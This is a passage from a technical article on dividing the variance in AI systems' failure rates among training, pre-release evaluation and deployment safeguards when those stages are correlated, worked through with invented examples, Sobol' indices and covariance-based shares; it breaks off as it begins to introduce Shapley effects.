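# Attributing variance in AI failure rates to training, evaluation and deployment safeguards when the stages are correlated

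## Failure rates, pipeline stages and three kinds of correlation

AI systems differ widely in how often they fail. Of two customer-service chatbots that seem alike to users, one might give out private data once in a thousand conversations and the other once in fifty thousand. The *failure rate*, written F, is the fraction of uses in which a deployed system fails or causes the harm being counted, such as a data leak, a wrong drug dose or help with a crime. Regulators, insurers and developers want to know where differences in F come from. Three stages are usually considered as sources: training, evaluation before release, and safeguards in deployment. Variance attribution tries to determine how much each stage contributes to those differences. Most methods give a clear answer when the stages vary independently of one another, but the stages of real systems seldom do.

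Training sets a model's internal numbers, first from a very large body of data and then from feedback on its behaviour. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the outputs they rate well. Evaluation means testing the trained model before release, often with testers who try to make it misbehave. Safeguards act while the public uses the system. They include filters that screen requests and answers, software that monitors for suspicious accounts, and staff who can cut off access. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) similarly separates "forward alignment", which works through training and design, from "backward alignment", which includes monitoring, adversarial evaluation and governance controls.

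### The failure rate as a product

Each stage contributes a multiplier to F, its *stage factor*. The factor for training, h, is the trained model's raw harmful-output rate: how often it would cause the harm with nothing around it. The factor for evaluation, m, is the fraction of that harm which evaluation fails to find and get fixed. The factor for deployment, d, is the fraction of the rest that the safeguards let through. So

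F = h × m × d.

Suppose h is 2%, m is 0.5 and d is 0.1. Out of 100,000 uses, the raw model would fail in 2,000. Evaluation and the fixes that follow it leave 1,000 of those failures. The safeguards stop 900 and the remaining 100 get through, so F is 0.1%.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general version for layers of defence. If the layers fail independently, the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of their miss rates. This formula requires independence because each miss rate describes a layer on its own. F = h × m × d holds without that condition because d is defined as a fraction of what remains after evaluation. But an analyst who measures the safeguards on a different set of harmful outputs and uses the result as d is assuming independence again.

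Evaluation lowers harm only through what the developer fixes or withholds because of it. If testers find two-thirds of the harmful behaviour and the developer fixes three-quarters of what they find, half the harm goes away and m is 0.5. If the developer files the same findings and releases the model unchanged, m is 1. Fixing often means more training. By convention, h describes the model as it arrived at evaluation, so retraining in response to a test result counts towards m. A developer may also withhold a risky feature, which lowers m. If it withholds the whole system, there is no F to record and the system never appears in data on released products.

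Products are awkward to split, so analysts usually take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Write T, E and D for the natural logarithms of h, m and d. Then

ln F = T + E + D.

For the numbers above, this becomes −6.91 = −3.91 − 0.69 − 2.30. An increase of 0.69 on this scale doubles the failure rate, and an increase of 1 multiplies it by about 2.7, whatever the starting rate. That suits failure rates, where the gap between 0.01% and 0.02% is about as interesting as the gap between 1% and 2%.

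### Lowering the rate and explaining the differences

People often confuse how much a stage lowers the failure rate with how much it accounts for differences in failure rate between systems.

The question of how much a stage lowers the failure rate makes sense for a single system if the comparison is stated. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defines the strength of a cause as the level of the effect with the cause in place, minus the level under a stated alternative, with everything else held equal. (ANOVA, or analysis of variance, is the standard statistical technique for dividing variation among its sources.) In the system above, F would be 1% without the safeguards and 0.2% without the evaluation, compared with the actual 0.1%. The alternative for training is harder to choose, because an untrained model does nothing recognisable, good or bad. A sensible baseline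 might be the same model before its safety training.

Even for one system, the percentage points of harm avoided can't be divided uniquely among the stages. If we count evaluation first, it removes 1 point (from 2% to 1%) and the safeguards remove 0.9. If we count the safeguards first, they remove 1.8 points and evaluation removes 0.1. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 1974) illustrates the problem with two workmen. If both men lay bricks, counting each man's bricks is a fair measure of his contribution. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks is absurd. Stages whose effects multiply are like the second case. Ratios don't depend on the order, since evaluation cuts the rate by a factor of 2 and the safeguards cut it by a factor of 10 either way, but someone still has to decide that ratios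 are what matter.

Suppose every developer in an industry buys the same filter, with d equal to 0.1 everywhere. The filter stops nine in ten harmful outputs, but it accounts for none of the differences between systems because it is the same in all of them. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) describes this problem in epidemiology. If everyone in a population has the same exposure to a necessary cause of a disease, comparing individuals within that population will reveal only markers of susceptibility, not the cause.

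Lewontin argued that the analysis of variance changes the object of study "almost without noticing it", from a value to its deviation from the average. Someone who sets out to learn what produces the failure rate ends up explaining why some systems fail more often than average. That explanation is still useful to a hospital that wants to know what separates good products from bad ones, or to an inspector who has time to examine five releases out of fifty. Northcott grants that spread is the right thing to study for someone who wants uniformity, such as a supplier whose customer insists on plants of equal height, but he objects that the technique can track nothing else.

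### Variance, covariance and the law of total variance

The *variance* of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. Its square root, the *standard deviation*, measures spread in the quantity's original units. The *covariance* of two quantities is the average product of their distances from their means. It is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. The *correlation* is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to +1.

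Four invented systems are enough to illustrate all of these. Their evaluation is identical, so only T and D vary. The table gives each system's T and D as differences from the average of the four.

| System | T | D | T + D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +2 |

The variance of T is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1. The variance of D is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. Their covariance is also (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, so their correlation is 0.5 / (1 × 0.71), or about 0.7. Systems with worse training also tend to have leakier safeguards. The last column is the distance of ln F from its average, and its variance is (4 + 1 + 1 + 4) / 4 = 2.5, which is more than the 1.5 from adding the variances of T and D. The extra 1.0 is twice the covariance, and attribution methods differ mainly in which stage they assign it to.

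The *law of total variance* splits a variance in two by means of some piece of information. For a quantity Y and a piece of information X,

Var(Y) = Mean[Var(Y | X)] + Var(Mean[Y | X]),

where the upright bar means "among cases with the same X". The first term is the average spread left over inside the groups that share an X. The second is the spread between the averages of those groups, and statisticians call it the part that X "explains". In the table, let Y be ln F and let X be T. Systems 1 and 2 share a T, their average is −1.5, and each lies 0.5 from it, so the variance inside that group is 0.25. Systems 3 and 4 mirror them at +1.5. The leftover part is therefore 0.25, the explained part is 1.5² = 2.25, and the two add up to 2.5 as they should.

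Here, the variance that X "explains" is how much the spread shrinks, on average, once X is known. This can differ greatly from how much damage X does. In *Commonly used estimates of the genetic contribution to disease*, Björk, Andersson and Ahlbom (2019) describe a gene variant that makes up 20% of the copies of that gene in a population and doubles the risk of a disease with each copy a person carries. With a background risk of 1%, the variant explains 2.4% of the variance in susceptibility, but cancelling its effect would prevent 31% of cases. This is because small shifts in susceptibility add little to the overall spread but push many people over the threshold into illness.

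### Variance of what, over which population

A single system can have a failure rate, but variance in failure rates is defined only across a population of systems. Any claim about how much of that variance a stage explains is therefore about a particular population, even if that population is unstated.

The population might be successive releases from one developer. If that developer uses the same safeguards for all its models, D hardly varies and the differences in F come from training and evaluation. If the population is a set of developers, D may vary a great deal. The population might also be configurations of a single model, such as one with the filter on, one with it off and one with a stricter threshold. T is then constant, so training explains none of the variance, even though the same training produced every harmful output in the data. Finally, there may be only one system, not yet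 released, and an analyst with a range of guesses about h, m and d. The variance then reflects the analyst's uncertainty about the system's single true failure rate, and better evidence would reduce the variance without making the system safer.

*Epidemiology in a Changing World* (Pearce, 2010) uses a hypothetical case about smoking to show how much the population matters. In both of two periods, 2,000 in 10,000 smokers and 200 in 10,000 non-smokers get lung cancer, so the effect of smoking on a person's risk doesn't change. Half the population smokes in the earlier period and 90% in the later one. Because people differ less in whether they smoke in the later period, smoking explains less of the variation in lung cancer, 2% compared with about 8% earlier. But the fraction of cases that smoking accounts for rises from 82% to 89%, because more people smoke.

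Pearce also uses a disease with the same structure as the multiplicative model. Phenylketonuria requires both a particular gene and a diet high in the amino acid phenylalanine. Nearly everyone on Earth eats such a diet and few people carry the gene, so nearly all the variation is genetic. On an imaginary planet where everyone has the gene and diets differ, all the variation is dietary. Every case on either planet still requires both the gene and the diet. Likewise, a harmful outcome from an AI system requires both a model that produces it and safeguards that let it pass, and whether the variance is attributed to the model or to the safeguards depends on which of them differs in the sample. Lewontin called the analysis of variance "a local analysis" for this reason. He was writing against the misuse of heritability in human genetics, and Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*,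 judge that his reasoning remains valid.

The share of variance a factor explains depends on the unit of analysis as well as the population. *Economic and social determinants of disease* (Marmot, 2001) reports that in a study of British civil servants, age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the variance in lung cancer deaths between individuals, while 95% of those deaths were among smokers. Most smokers do not die of lung cancer, so chance or unmeasured factors account for most of the variance between individuals. This is even more true of single uses of an AI system. If failure rates average 0.1% across equally used systems, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, then knowing which system handled a request explains roughly a thousandth of the variance in whether that request fails. A user might still cut the risk several times over by switching products.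 Attribution to stages therefore uses the failure rates of systems and leaves out chance variation between single requests.

### Three things called correlation

The claim that the stages of an AI pipeline "are correlated" can mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse.

*Quality correlation* is a correlation of stage factors across systems. It is positive when, for example, a small company rushes its safety training and buys a cheap filter while a large company spends heavily on both, so that high h goes with high d. It can also be negative, because a developer who knows that its model is rough may put it behind a very strict filter. In both cases the correlation is a property of a population of systems and cannot be observed in a single system.

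In *coincident failure*, two stages of a single system miss the same cases more often than they would if their failures were independent across cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how similar AI models that write, defend and test a program have the same blind spots, so a flaw that one of them overlooks tends to get past the others too. Dung and Mai consider ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. The chance of harm is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but one in ten if they always fail together, the same as with a single technique. In the multiplicative model, testing the filter on all harmful outputs gives the wrong value for d when failures coincide. Suppose evaluation misses half of the harmful outputs, and a filter would miss 15% of that half but only 5% of the half that evaluation caught. Tested on all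 of them, the filter misses 10%, but d should be 0.15 because the formula applies the filter only to what evaluation missed. With h at 2% and m at 0.5, the failure rate is 0.15% instead of 0.1%.

*Shared uncertainty* is a correlation between an analyst's errors about different stages that arises when the estimates rest on the same evidence. Suppose an analyst estimates both h and d from one set of test prompts that are cruder than real attacks. The model refuses more of these prompts than it would of real attacks, and the filter catches more of what gets through, so both estimates are too low, even if nothing in the system links training with safeguards. Using the same grader for several stages can also correlate the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it, so an analyst who has one such judge mark all the outputs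 may err in the same direction about more than one stage.

Any of the three kinds of correlation can occur without the others. If all systems in a market were identical, there would be no quality correlation, but their stages could still share blind spots. Quality correlation can also occur without shared blind spots, and it is easy to mistake for coincident failure when the data combine several developers. Suppose a careful developer's evaluation misses 20% of harmful outputs and its filter misses 10%, while a careless developer's figures are 80% and 50%. Within each company, the two stages fail independently. If we pool equal numbers of harmful outputs from both companies, evaluation misses 50% and the filter misses 30%, so we would expect 15% to get past both if the stages were independent in the pooled data. The actual figure is 21%, the average of 2% and 40%. The extra 6 percentage points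 come entirely from the difference in quality between the companies, since neither product's stages share a blind spot.

### A running example

One set of invented numbers makes it possible to compare methods on equal terms. The medians are those of the system above: h is 2%, m is 0.5 and d is 0.1, for a median F of 0.1%. Across the population, T, E and D each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with these standard deviations:

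| Stage | Median factor | Standard deviation of its logarithm | Range for the middle two-thirds of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (h) | 2% | 1.0 | 0.7% to 5.4% |
| Evaluation (m) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 to 0.82 |
| Deployment safeguards (d) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.04 to 0.22 |

Normal distributions keep the algebra short but make the model slightly less realistic. In about 8% of systems they give m a value above 1, which is impossible because m is the fraction of harm that evaluation leaves behind. Someone fitting real data would want a distribution with a maximum of 1.

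The example has three cases, which differ only in how training and safeguards are correlated. E is independent of T and D in all three. In the *independent* case, T and D are also independent of each other. In the *aligned* case, T and D have a correlation of +0.5, so poorly trained models tend to have weaker safeguards. ("Aligned" here means that the two stages move in the same direction, and doesn't refer to the alignment of an AI's goals.) In the *compensating* case, the correlation is −0.5, so poorly trained models tend to have stricter safeguards. These numbers are most naturally read as quality correlation across a population of systems, but they could equally describe an analyst's shared uncertainty about one system, which would change their meaning but not the arithmetic.

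The median failure rate is 0.1% in all three cases, because correlation changes the spread of failure rates around the median but not the median itself. The cases differ for systems whose training is one standard deviation worse than the median, so that h is 5.4%, and whose evaluation is typical. In the independent case, these systems typically have average safeguards, with a median d of 0.1 and a median F of 0.27%. In the aligned case, the median d rises to 0.15 and the median F to 0.41%. In the compensating case, the median d falls to 0.067 and the median F to 0.18%.

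## Splitting the variance between stages, with and without correlation

The law of total variance splits the variance of a failure rate by one piece of information at a time, but a full attribution must cover all three stages and every combination of them. When the stages vary independently, the *functional analysis of variance* is a standard way to do this. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) traces it from the tables of experimental results that Fisher and Mackenzie analysed in 1923 to the general versions of Hoeffding (1948), Sobol' (1969) and Efron and Stein (1981). Engineers now use it for *sensitivity analysis*, the study of which uncertain inputs drive the output of a computer model.

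### Main effects and interactions

Four invented systems have identical evaluation (m = 0.5) and cover every combination of two levels of training and two levels of safeguards. Each cell gives F for one system.

| | d = 0.1 | d = 0.3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1% | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| h = 5% | 0.25% | 0.75% | 0.50% |
| Column average | 0.15% | 0.45% | 0.30% |

The overall average is 0.30%. The *main effect* of training is the distance of each row average from the overall average, which is 0.20 percentage points down or up. The main effect of the safeguards is 0.15 points down or up. Adding both main effects to the overall average gives a predicted rate of 0.65% for the worst system, but its actual rate is 0.75%. The best system has a predicted rate of −0.05%, which is impossible, and an actual rate of 0.05%. The actual rate differs from the prediction by 0.10 points in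 every cell, above in some cells and below in others. This difference is the *interaction*, the part of the effect of training that depends on the safeguards.

The variances of these parts, in squared percentage points, are 0.04 for training, 0.0225 for the safeguards and 0.01 for the interaction. They add up to 0.0725, the variance of the four failure rates, so training accounts for 55% of it, the safeguards for 31% and the interaction for 14%. The variances add up because the parts are uncorrelated. The two main effects are uncorrelated because each level of d occurs equally often with each level of h, and the interaction is uncorrelated with both because it averages zero along every row and column.

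The general version replaces row and column averages with means over a distribution. For an output Y, which can be F or ln F,

main effect of T = Mean[Y | T] − Mean[Y],

interaction of T and D = Mean[Y | T, D] − Mean[Y] − main effect of T − main effect of D.

The three-way interaction is what remains after subtracting all the smaller parts, so each combination of stages gets only what the smaller parts within it leave unexplained. Three stages give seven parts, whose variances add up to Var(Y). By Hoeffding's theorem, as Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023) state it in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, this decomposition is unique if the inputs are mutually independent and the output has a finite mean square.

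### First-order and total indices

Seven parts are manageable, but a model with 20 inputs has more than a million. Analysts therefore usually report two numbers for each input, known as *Sobol' indices*. For training they are

first-order index = Var(Mean[Y | T]) / Var(Y),

total index = Mean[Var(Y | E, D)] / Var(Y).

The first-order index is the fraction of the variance that knowing T alone would explain. The total index is the fraction that remains, on average, when everything except T is known. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) credits this index to Homma and Saltelli (1996). When the stages are independent, the total index equals the main effect of T plus every interaction that involves T. In the table of four systems, training has a first-order index of 55% and a total index of 69%, and the safeguards have 31% and 45%.

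The numerator of training's total index is half the average squared change in Y when a randomly chosen system keeps its evaluation and safeguards but receives the training of another system drawn at random. In the table, half of these swaps change nothing because the new h equals the old one. The rest change F by 0.20 points with the stricter safeguards or 0.60 points with the weaker ones. The average squared change is 0.10, and half of that is 0.05, which is 69% of 0.0725.

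The following rules all assume that the stages are independent. A stage's total index is never smaller than its first-order index. First-order indices add up to at most 100%, and total indices add up to at least 100% because every interaction counts once for each stage in it. A stage with a large first-order index matters, and an analyst can ignore a stage whose total index is close to zero.

### The same population on two scales

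In the independent case of the running example, ln F is T + E + D, with no interactions, and its variance is 1.00 + 0.25 + 0.64 = 1.89. Training accounts for 53% of this variance, evaluation for 13% and the safeguards for 34%. Each stage's first-order and total indices are equal.

For F itself, it helps to write each stage factor relative to its own mean: h is its mean times (1 + a), m its mean times (1 + b), and d its mean times (1 + c), where a, b and c average zero. Then F is its mean times

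(1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c) = 1 + a + b + c + ab + ac + bc + abc.

The seven terms after the 1 are the main effects and interactions. When the logarithm of a factor is normal with variance v, the variance of its relative deviation is e^v − 1, which gives 1.72 for a, 0.28 for b and 0.90 for c. The variance of a product of these deviations is the product of their variances, for example 1.54 for ac. The seven variances sum to 5.62.

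| Stage | Share of Var(ln F) | First-order index for F | Total index for F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 53% | 31% | 74% |
| Evaluation | 13% | 5% | 26% |
| Deployment safeguards | 34% | 16% | 56% |
| Interactions | 0% | 48% | counted above |

The interaction between training and safeguards alone accounts for 27% of the variance of F, more than the safeguards do by themselves. The columns describe the same systems, so whether stages "interact" depends on what the analyst means by no interaction. On the logarithmic scale, no interaction means that a better filter divides the failure rate by the same number whatever model is behind it. On the original scale, it means that the filter removes the same number of percentage points whatever the model, which can't be true of a filter that stops a fraction of the harm.

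The two scales also weight systems differently. In the running example, the worst 1% of systems contribute about 72% of the variance of F but only about 7% of the variance of ln F. A system at the threshold of that worst 1% has a failure rate of about 2.4%, typically with h = 11%, m = 0.76 and d = 0.30, so all three stages are worse than usual. Variance on the original scale therefore mostly measures how stages combine in a few very bad systems, and it depends heavily on the shape of the distributions far from the median, where there are the fewest records.

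The stages rank the same on both scales in this example, but the rankings can differ. Suppose h is 1% in half of all systems and 3% in the other half, while d is 0.1 in 99 systems out of 100 and 1 in the last, which shipped with its filter switched off. If the two stages are independent and evaluation is identical everywhere, training accounts for 85% of the variance of ln F. On F itself, the safeguards have a first-order index of 62% and training has one of 23%. The switched-off filter is too rare to add much to the variance of ln F, but it produces by far the highest failure rates.

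Plischke (2013), in *Transformations and Invariance in Global Sensitivity Analysis*, gives a more extreme case with two independent standard normal inputs, Y = exp(X₁ + 2X₂). On the logarithmic scale, X₁ accounts for 20% of the variance. On the original scale, its first-order index is 1.2% and its total index is 63.7%. Estimates from simulated data converged on the logarithmic scale but not on the original one, though Plischke warns that the transformed results do not readily translate back to the original scale. Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues (2014), in *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments*, likewise found that transformations can make estimates converge when they otherwise would not, but might mislead if the measure of importance changes with the scale. They study measures that compare whole probability distributions and stay the same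 under any increasing transformation, but these measures do not divide the variance into parts.

The choice of scale matters less when the spread is small. *Using sparse polynomial chaos expansions for the global sensitivity analysis* (2015) analyses a groundwater model on both scales and predicts similar trends from them. The model's output has a standard deviation of about half its mean. If F in the running example had that spread, with the same proportions between the stages, interactions would account for only about 6% of its variance. But the standard deviation of F is actually 2.4 times its mean, and failure rates that differ by factors of ten or more between products will have a similar spread.

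An insurer, or anyone else who pays for each failure, has reason to work with F, since a system that fails in 2% of uses costs twenty times as much as one that fails in 0.1%. Someone who wants to know why one product fails several times as often as another should work with ln F, because differences in ln F correspond to ratios of F. The logarithmic scale also removes the interactions from the running example, so any change when the stages become correlated must come from the correlation.

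### What correlation does to the indices

In the aligned case, the covariance of T and D is 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.4. Evaluation is still independent of both, so

Var(ln F) = Var(T) + Var(E) + Var(D) + 2 Cov(T, D) = 1.89 + 0.80 = 2.69.

In the compensating case, the covariance is −0.4 and the total variance is 1.09. The stages' own variances still add up to 1.89, which is now more than the total. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) describes allocating these covariance terms as the main difficulty with dependent inputs.

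Suppose an analyst of the aligned case learns T first. A system whose T is 1 above average has a D that is, on average, 0.4 above average, so its ln F is on average 1.4 above average. T therefore explains 1.4² × 1.00 = 1.96 of the variance in ln F, or 73% of the total of 2.69. If the analyst already knows E and D, T adds less. Because the correlation between T and D is 0.5, D already explains 0.5² = 25% of the variance of T. Training then adds the remaining 0.75, or 28% of the total.

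These two figures are the variance that training adds to what the stages before it explain (its *ordered component*) when it is placed first and when it is placed last. They are also its first-order and total indices, respectively. The first-order index is 45 percentage points higher than the total index, which cannot happen when the stages are independent.

| | Variance of ln F | Training, first / last | Evaluation, first / last | Safeguards, first / last |
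|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.89 | 53% / 53% | 13% / 13% | 34% / 34% |
| Aligned | 2.69 | 73% / 28% | 9% / 9% | 63% / 18% |
| Compensating | 1.09 | 33% / 69% | 23% / 23% | 8% / 44% |

*Sobol' indices for problems defined in non-rectangular domains* (2016) explains the reversal: when inputs are dependent, an input's first-order index includes the contribution it makes through its dependence on the others, and its total index excludes that contribution. In the aligned case, the first-order indices of the three stages add up to 145% and the total indices to 55%. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) notes that the first-order sum can exceed the output variance and the total sum can fall below it. The excess comes from double counting, because a weak model and leaky safeguards predict each other and each stage's index therefore counts information that the other also carries.

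The compensating case could mislead an analyst more easily, because its indices look normal. Each total index is at least as large as its first-order index, and the first-order indices add up to 64%. If the stages were independent, interactions would account for the other 36%, but ln F is still a plain sum with no interactions. Knowing only that a model is weak does little to predict its failure rate, because its safeguards are probably strict. Knowing both stages improves the prediction much more than the two separate figures suggest.

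*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) derives when the total index is larger or smaller than the first-order index for a sum of two correlated normal inputs. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the total index is at least as large as the first-order index for correlations between −0.8 and 0, and smaller at all other correlations. For the running example, the same formula gives a range of about −0.98 to 0. So even a modest positive correlation makes the total index smaller than the first-order index, which is impossible with independent inputs, while almost any negative correlation makes it larger, which can be mistaken for interaction.

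With very strong positive correlation, the total index fails as a test of which inputs to ignore. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) warns that total indices can tend to zero as correlations approach one. If the correlation between T and D in the running example were 0.95, training alone would explain 91% of the variance and the safeguards alone 90%, but their total indices would be 3% and 2%. An analyst could drop either stage from the data with almost no loss, but dropping both because of their low total indices would leave only evaluation, which explains 7% of the variance.

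*Local Polynomial Estimation for Sensitivity Analysis on Models With Correlated Inputs* (2008) points out that the first-order index identifies the input that would reduce the output variance most if it were fixed, whether or not the inputs are independent. Here "fixed" must mean that the analyst learns the value of T and the other stages vary as they do among systems with that T. An inspector who has time to examine only one stage of each aligned system should therefore examine training, which would reduce the variance by an expected 73%. That figure does not apply if a regulator forces every developer to train equally well, since that might leave the safeguards as they are.

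Indices computed on F itself mix the effects of correlation and interaction. In the aligned case, training has a first-order index of 44% and a total index of 57%, so the total index no longer falls below the first-order index, which would be a sign of correlation. The total index includes training's interactions with the other stages but excludes the variance training shares with the safeguards, so the difference between the two indices no longer measures either effect.

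### Why the decomposition is no longer unique

The three stages can be ordered in six ways, but because evaluation is independent of the other two, the split depends only on whether training comes before the safeguards. In the aligned case, putting training first attributes 73% of the variance to training, 9% to evaluation and 18% to the safeguards. Putting the safeguards first changes these shares to 28%, 9% and 63%. Both splits account for all the variance and follow correctly from the same data. The variances and covariances can't determine which order to use, though knowing which stage causes the other to change may give a reason to choose one.

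It is natural to hope that Hoeffding's recipe would settle the matter, since it treats all stages alike and needs no order. Apply it to ln F in the aligned case, with each stage measured from its average. The main effect of training is 1.4 T, as before, and the main effect of the safeguards is 1.625 D. The interaction is then

T + D − 1.4 T − 1.625 D = −0.4 T − 0.625 D.

The recipe has produced an interaction term even though the sum contains no interaction. The parts are also correlated with one another, so their variances sum to 4.51 rather than the actual variance of 2.69. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, use a two-variable sum of this kind to show how the standard construction fails.

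One way to remove the correlation is to rewrite one stage in terms of another. The safeguards in the aligned case can be written as D = 0.4 T + D′, where D′ is the part of D that training does not predict, with a variance of 0.48. Then ln F = 1.4 T + E + D′, and its three terms are independent, so Hoeffding's theorem applies and gives the shares with training first in the order. But T = 0.625 D + T′, where T′ has a variance of 0.75, is equally valid. It turns ln F into 1.625 D + E + T′ and gives the shares with the safeguards first. The theorem guarantees one decomposition for each set of independent terms, but correlated stages can be rewritten as more than one set. Iooss and Prieur note that there are as many such transformations as orders of the inputs.

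Another repair keeps the original stages and relaxes the requirement that all parts be uncorrelated. Stone (1994) and Hooker developed a version in which an interaction must be uncorrelated with the main effects of the stages it involves, but main effects may be correlated with one another. For ln F, this rule sensibly gives the parts T, E and D, with no interaction. *L2 Boosting on generalized Hoeffding decomposition for dependent variables* (2013) explains that a function can generally be split into such parts in more than one way, and that the split is unique only under extra orthogonality conditions, which specify which parts must be uncorrelated.

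Owen and Prieur object that the conditions used to justify this approach rule out many ordinary populations. The conditions fail for normal variables with any nonzero correlation, including those of the running example, and also when some combinations never occur. Suppose developers in a market release strong models with or without a filter, but weak models only with one. Swapping a weak model into a system that has no filter would then produce a system outside the population, so the total index could no longer be interpreted in terms of that swap.

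Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues later proved a decomposition under milder conditions. They require that no set of inputs completely determine another, and they limit the strength of the remaining dependence. The decomposition is unique once they choose how the parts relate to one another, but they say that a different choice could lead to a different decomposition. According to *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), closed formulas exist for independent inputs but not for dependent ones, and computing the parts in practice remains an open problem, although a recent algorithm estimates them from data with ensembles of decision trees. The parts are obvious for ln F, but decomposing F itself would mean facing this general problem.

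### The covariance rule

If the parts of ln F are T, E and D, the remaining problem is what to do with the covariance. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues define two contributions for each part: a *structural* one, which is its own variance, and a *correlative* one, which is its covariance with the other parts. For training in the aligned case these are 1.0 and 0.4. Their sum is the covariance of T with ln F, and dividing by the variance of ln F gives a simple rule:

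share of a stage = Cov(stage, ln F) / Var(ln F).

The shares always add up to 100%, because the covariances of T, E and D with their sum add up to the variance of the sum. The table also includes a case with a correlation of −0.9.

| Correlation of T and D | Variance of ln F | Training | Evaluation | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.89 | 53% | 13% | 34% |
| +0.5 | 2.69 | 52% | 9% | 39% |
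| −0.5 | 1.09 | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| −0.9 | 0.45 | 62% | 56% | −18% |

These shares are more stable than the ordered components when correlations are moderate. Training gets a little over half of the variance in each of the first three rows, while its first-order index ranges from 33% to 73%. Evaluation's share rises from 9% to 56% between the second row and the last because its variance stays at 0.25 while the total falls.

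Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari (2016) derive the same rule from game theory in *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value*. They consider an investor who wants to allocate a portfolio's risk to its assets. They add the assets one at a time and assign each the variance it adds, averaged over all possible orders. In the aligned case, the safeguards add 0.64 if they join before training and 0.64 + 0.80 = 1.44 if they join after it. The average, 1.04, is the covariance of D with ln F, so the rule splits the term 2 Cov(T, D) evenly between the two stages. The rule averages the variance of partial sums, whereas the Shapley effects, a related measure, average the variance that the stages explain and give different answers.

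The even split is a convention, but the resulting share also has a meaning that doesn't depend on it. A stage's share is the slope of a regression of that stage on ln F, which is the fraction of the difference in ln F between two systems that one should expect to find in that stage. In the aligned case, if one system's failure rate is ten times another's, its h is on average 3.3 times as high, its m 1.2 times and its d 2.4 times. The three multipliers have a product of ten, and each stage's covariance share is the log of its multiplier divided by ln 10. This interpretation works for ln F because ln F is a sum. F itself is a product, so the rule has no equivalent for F until someone chooses how to divide the product into parts that add up.

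### Negative shares

At a correlation of −0.9, the safeguards' share of the variance is −18%. The covariance of D with ln F is 0.64 − 0.72 = −0.08, and dividing by 0.45 gives the share. With these standard deviations, the safeguards' share is negative whenever the correlation is below −0.8. Training's share is never negative, because training varies more than the safeguards do. Owen and Prieur observe that a variable gets a negative value when it is negatively correlated with another variable that has a much greater variance.

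A negative share means that systems with higher failure rates tend to have stricter safeguards. If one system in this population fails ten times as often as another, on average its h is 4.2 times as high and its m 3.6 times as high, while its safeguards let through a third less. The safeguards offset part of the difference that the other stages make. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues interpret such a value as a reward for hedging. In their example, one asset always moves twice as far as another, in the opposite direction. The total variance is 1, and the allocations are 2 for the asset that moves more and −1 for the other.

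Removing the median system's safeguards would raise its failure rate tenfold whatever the correlation, so the −18% doesn't mean that strict safeguards cause failures. The safeguards also carry information, since at a correlation of −0.9, knowing D alone explains 2% of the variance and learning it after the other stages adds 27%. Explained variance can't be negative, so the −18% can't be a fraction of it. Owen and Prieur also object to using negative values to rank importance, because an input with no effect on the output gets zero and so ranks above an input that affects the output but has a negative value.

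The size of a negative share also depends on how much variance is left, so it needs as much care as the sign. If evaluation were identical in all systems and the correlation were still −0.9, the variance of ln F would fall to 0.20. Training would then get 140% and the safeguards −40%, even though the relation between them would be the same as before. At the limit, perfect compensation leaves no variance to allocate. *Geometrical representation and dependence structure of three-dimensional Bernoulli distributions* (2025) applies the covariance allocation to three dependent yes-or-no variables and includes such a case. Each variable equals 1 with probability one third, but the dependence makes their sum always 1, so all three allocations are zero.

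A negative share also suggests that making the safeguards identical everywhere would increase the differences between systems. At a correlation of −0.9, giving every system the same d would raise the variance of ln F from 0.45 to 1.25 if training and evaluation stayed unchanged. The variance can also rise when the share is positive. In the compensating case, the safeguards' share is +22%, but giving every system the same d would still raise the variance from 1.09 to 1.25. This is because the covariance share describes only the effect of a small change. In that case, the variance of ln F falls as the spread of D shrinks to about five-eighths of its original size. If the spread shrinks further, the variance rises again because the safeguards no longer make up for the differences in training.

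## Rules for dividing the shared variance

In the aligned case, training adds 0.75 to the explained variance of ln F if the analyst already knows the other two stages. On the same terms, the safeguards add 0.48 and evaluation adds 0.25, which brings the sum to 1.48 out of a total variance of 2.69. Training and the safeguards jointly explain the other 1.21, and whichever the analyst learns first appears to account for all of it. In the compensating case, the three separate contributions are the same, but the total variance is only 1.09, so the shared part is −0.39. It is negative because training and the safeguards mask each other's effects until the analyst knows both.

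The covariance rule is one way to divide the shared variance, but it can give a stage a negative share. Several other rules avoid this, though each has a different drawback.

### Shapley effects

Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earns together. Owen (2014) applied it to variance, with the inputs as players and explained variance as earnings. For any group of stages,

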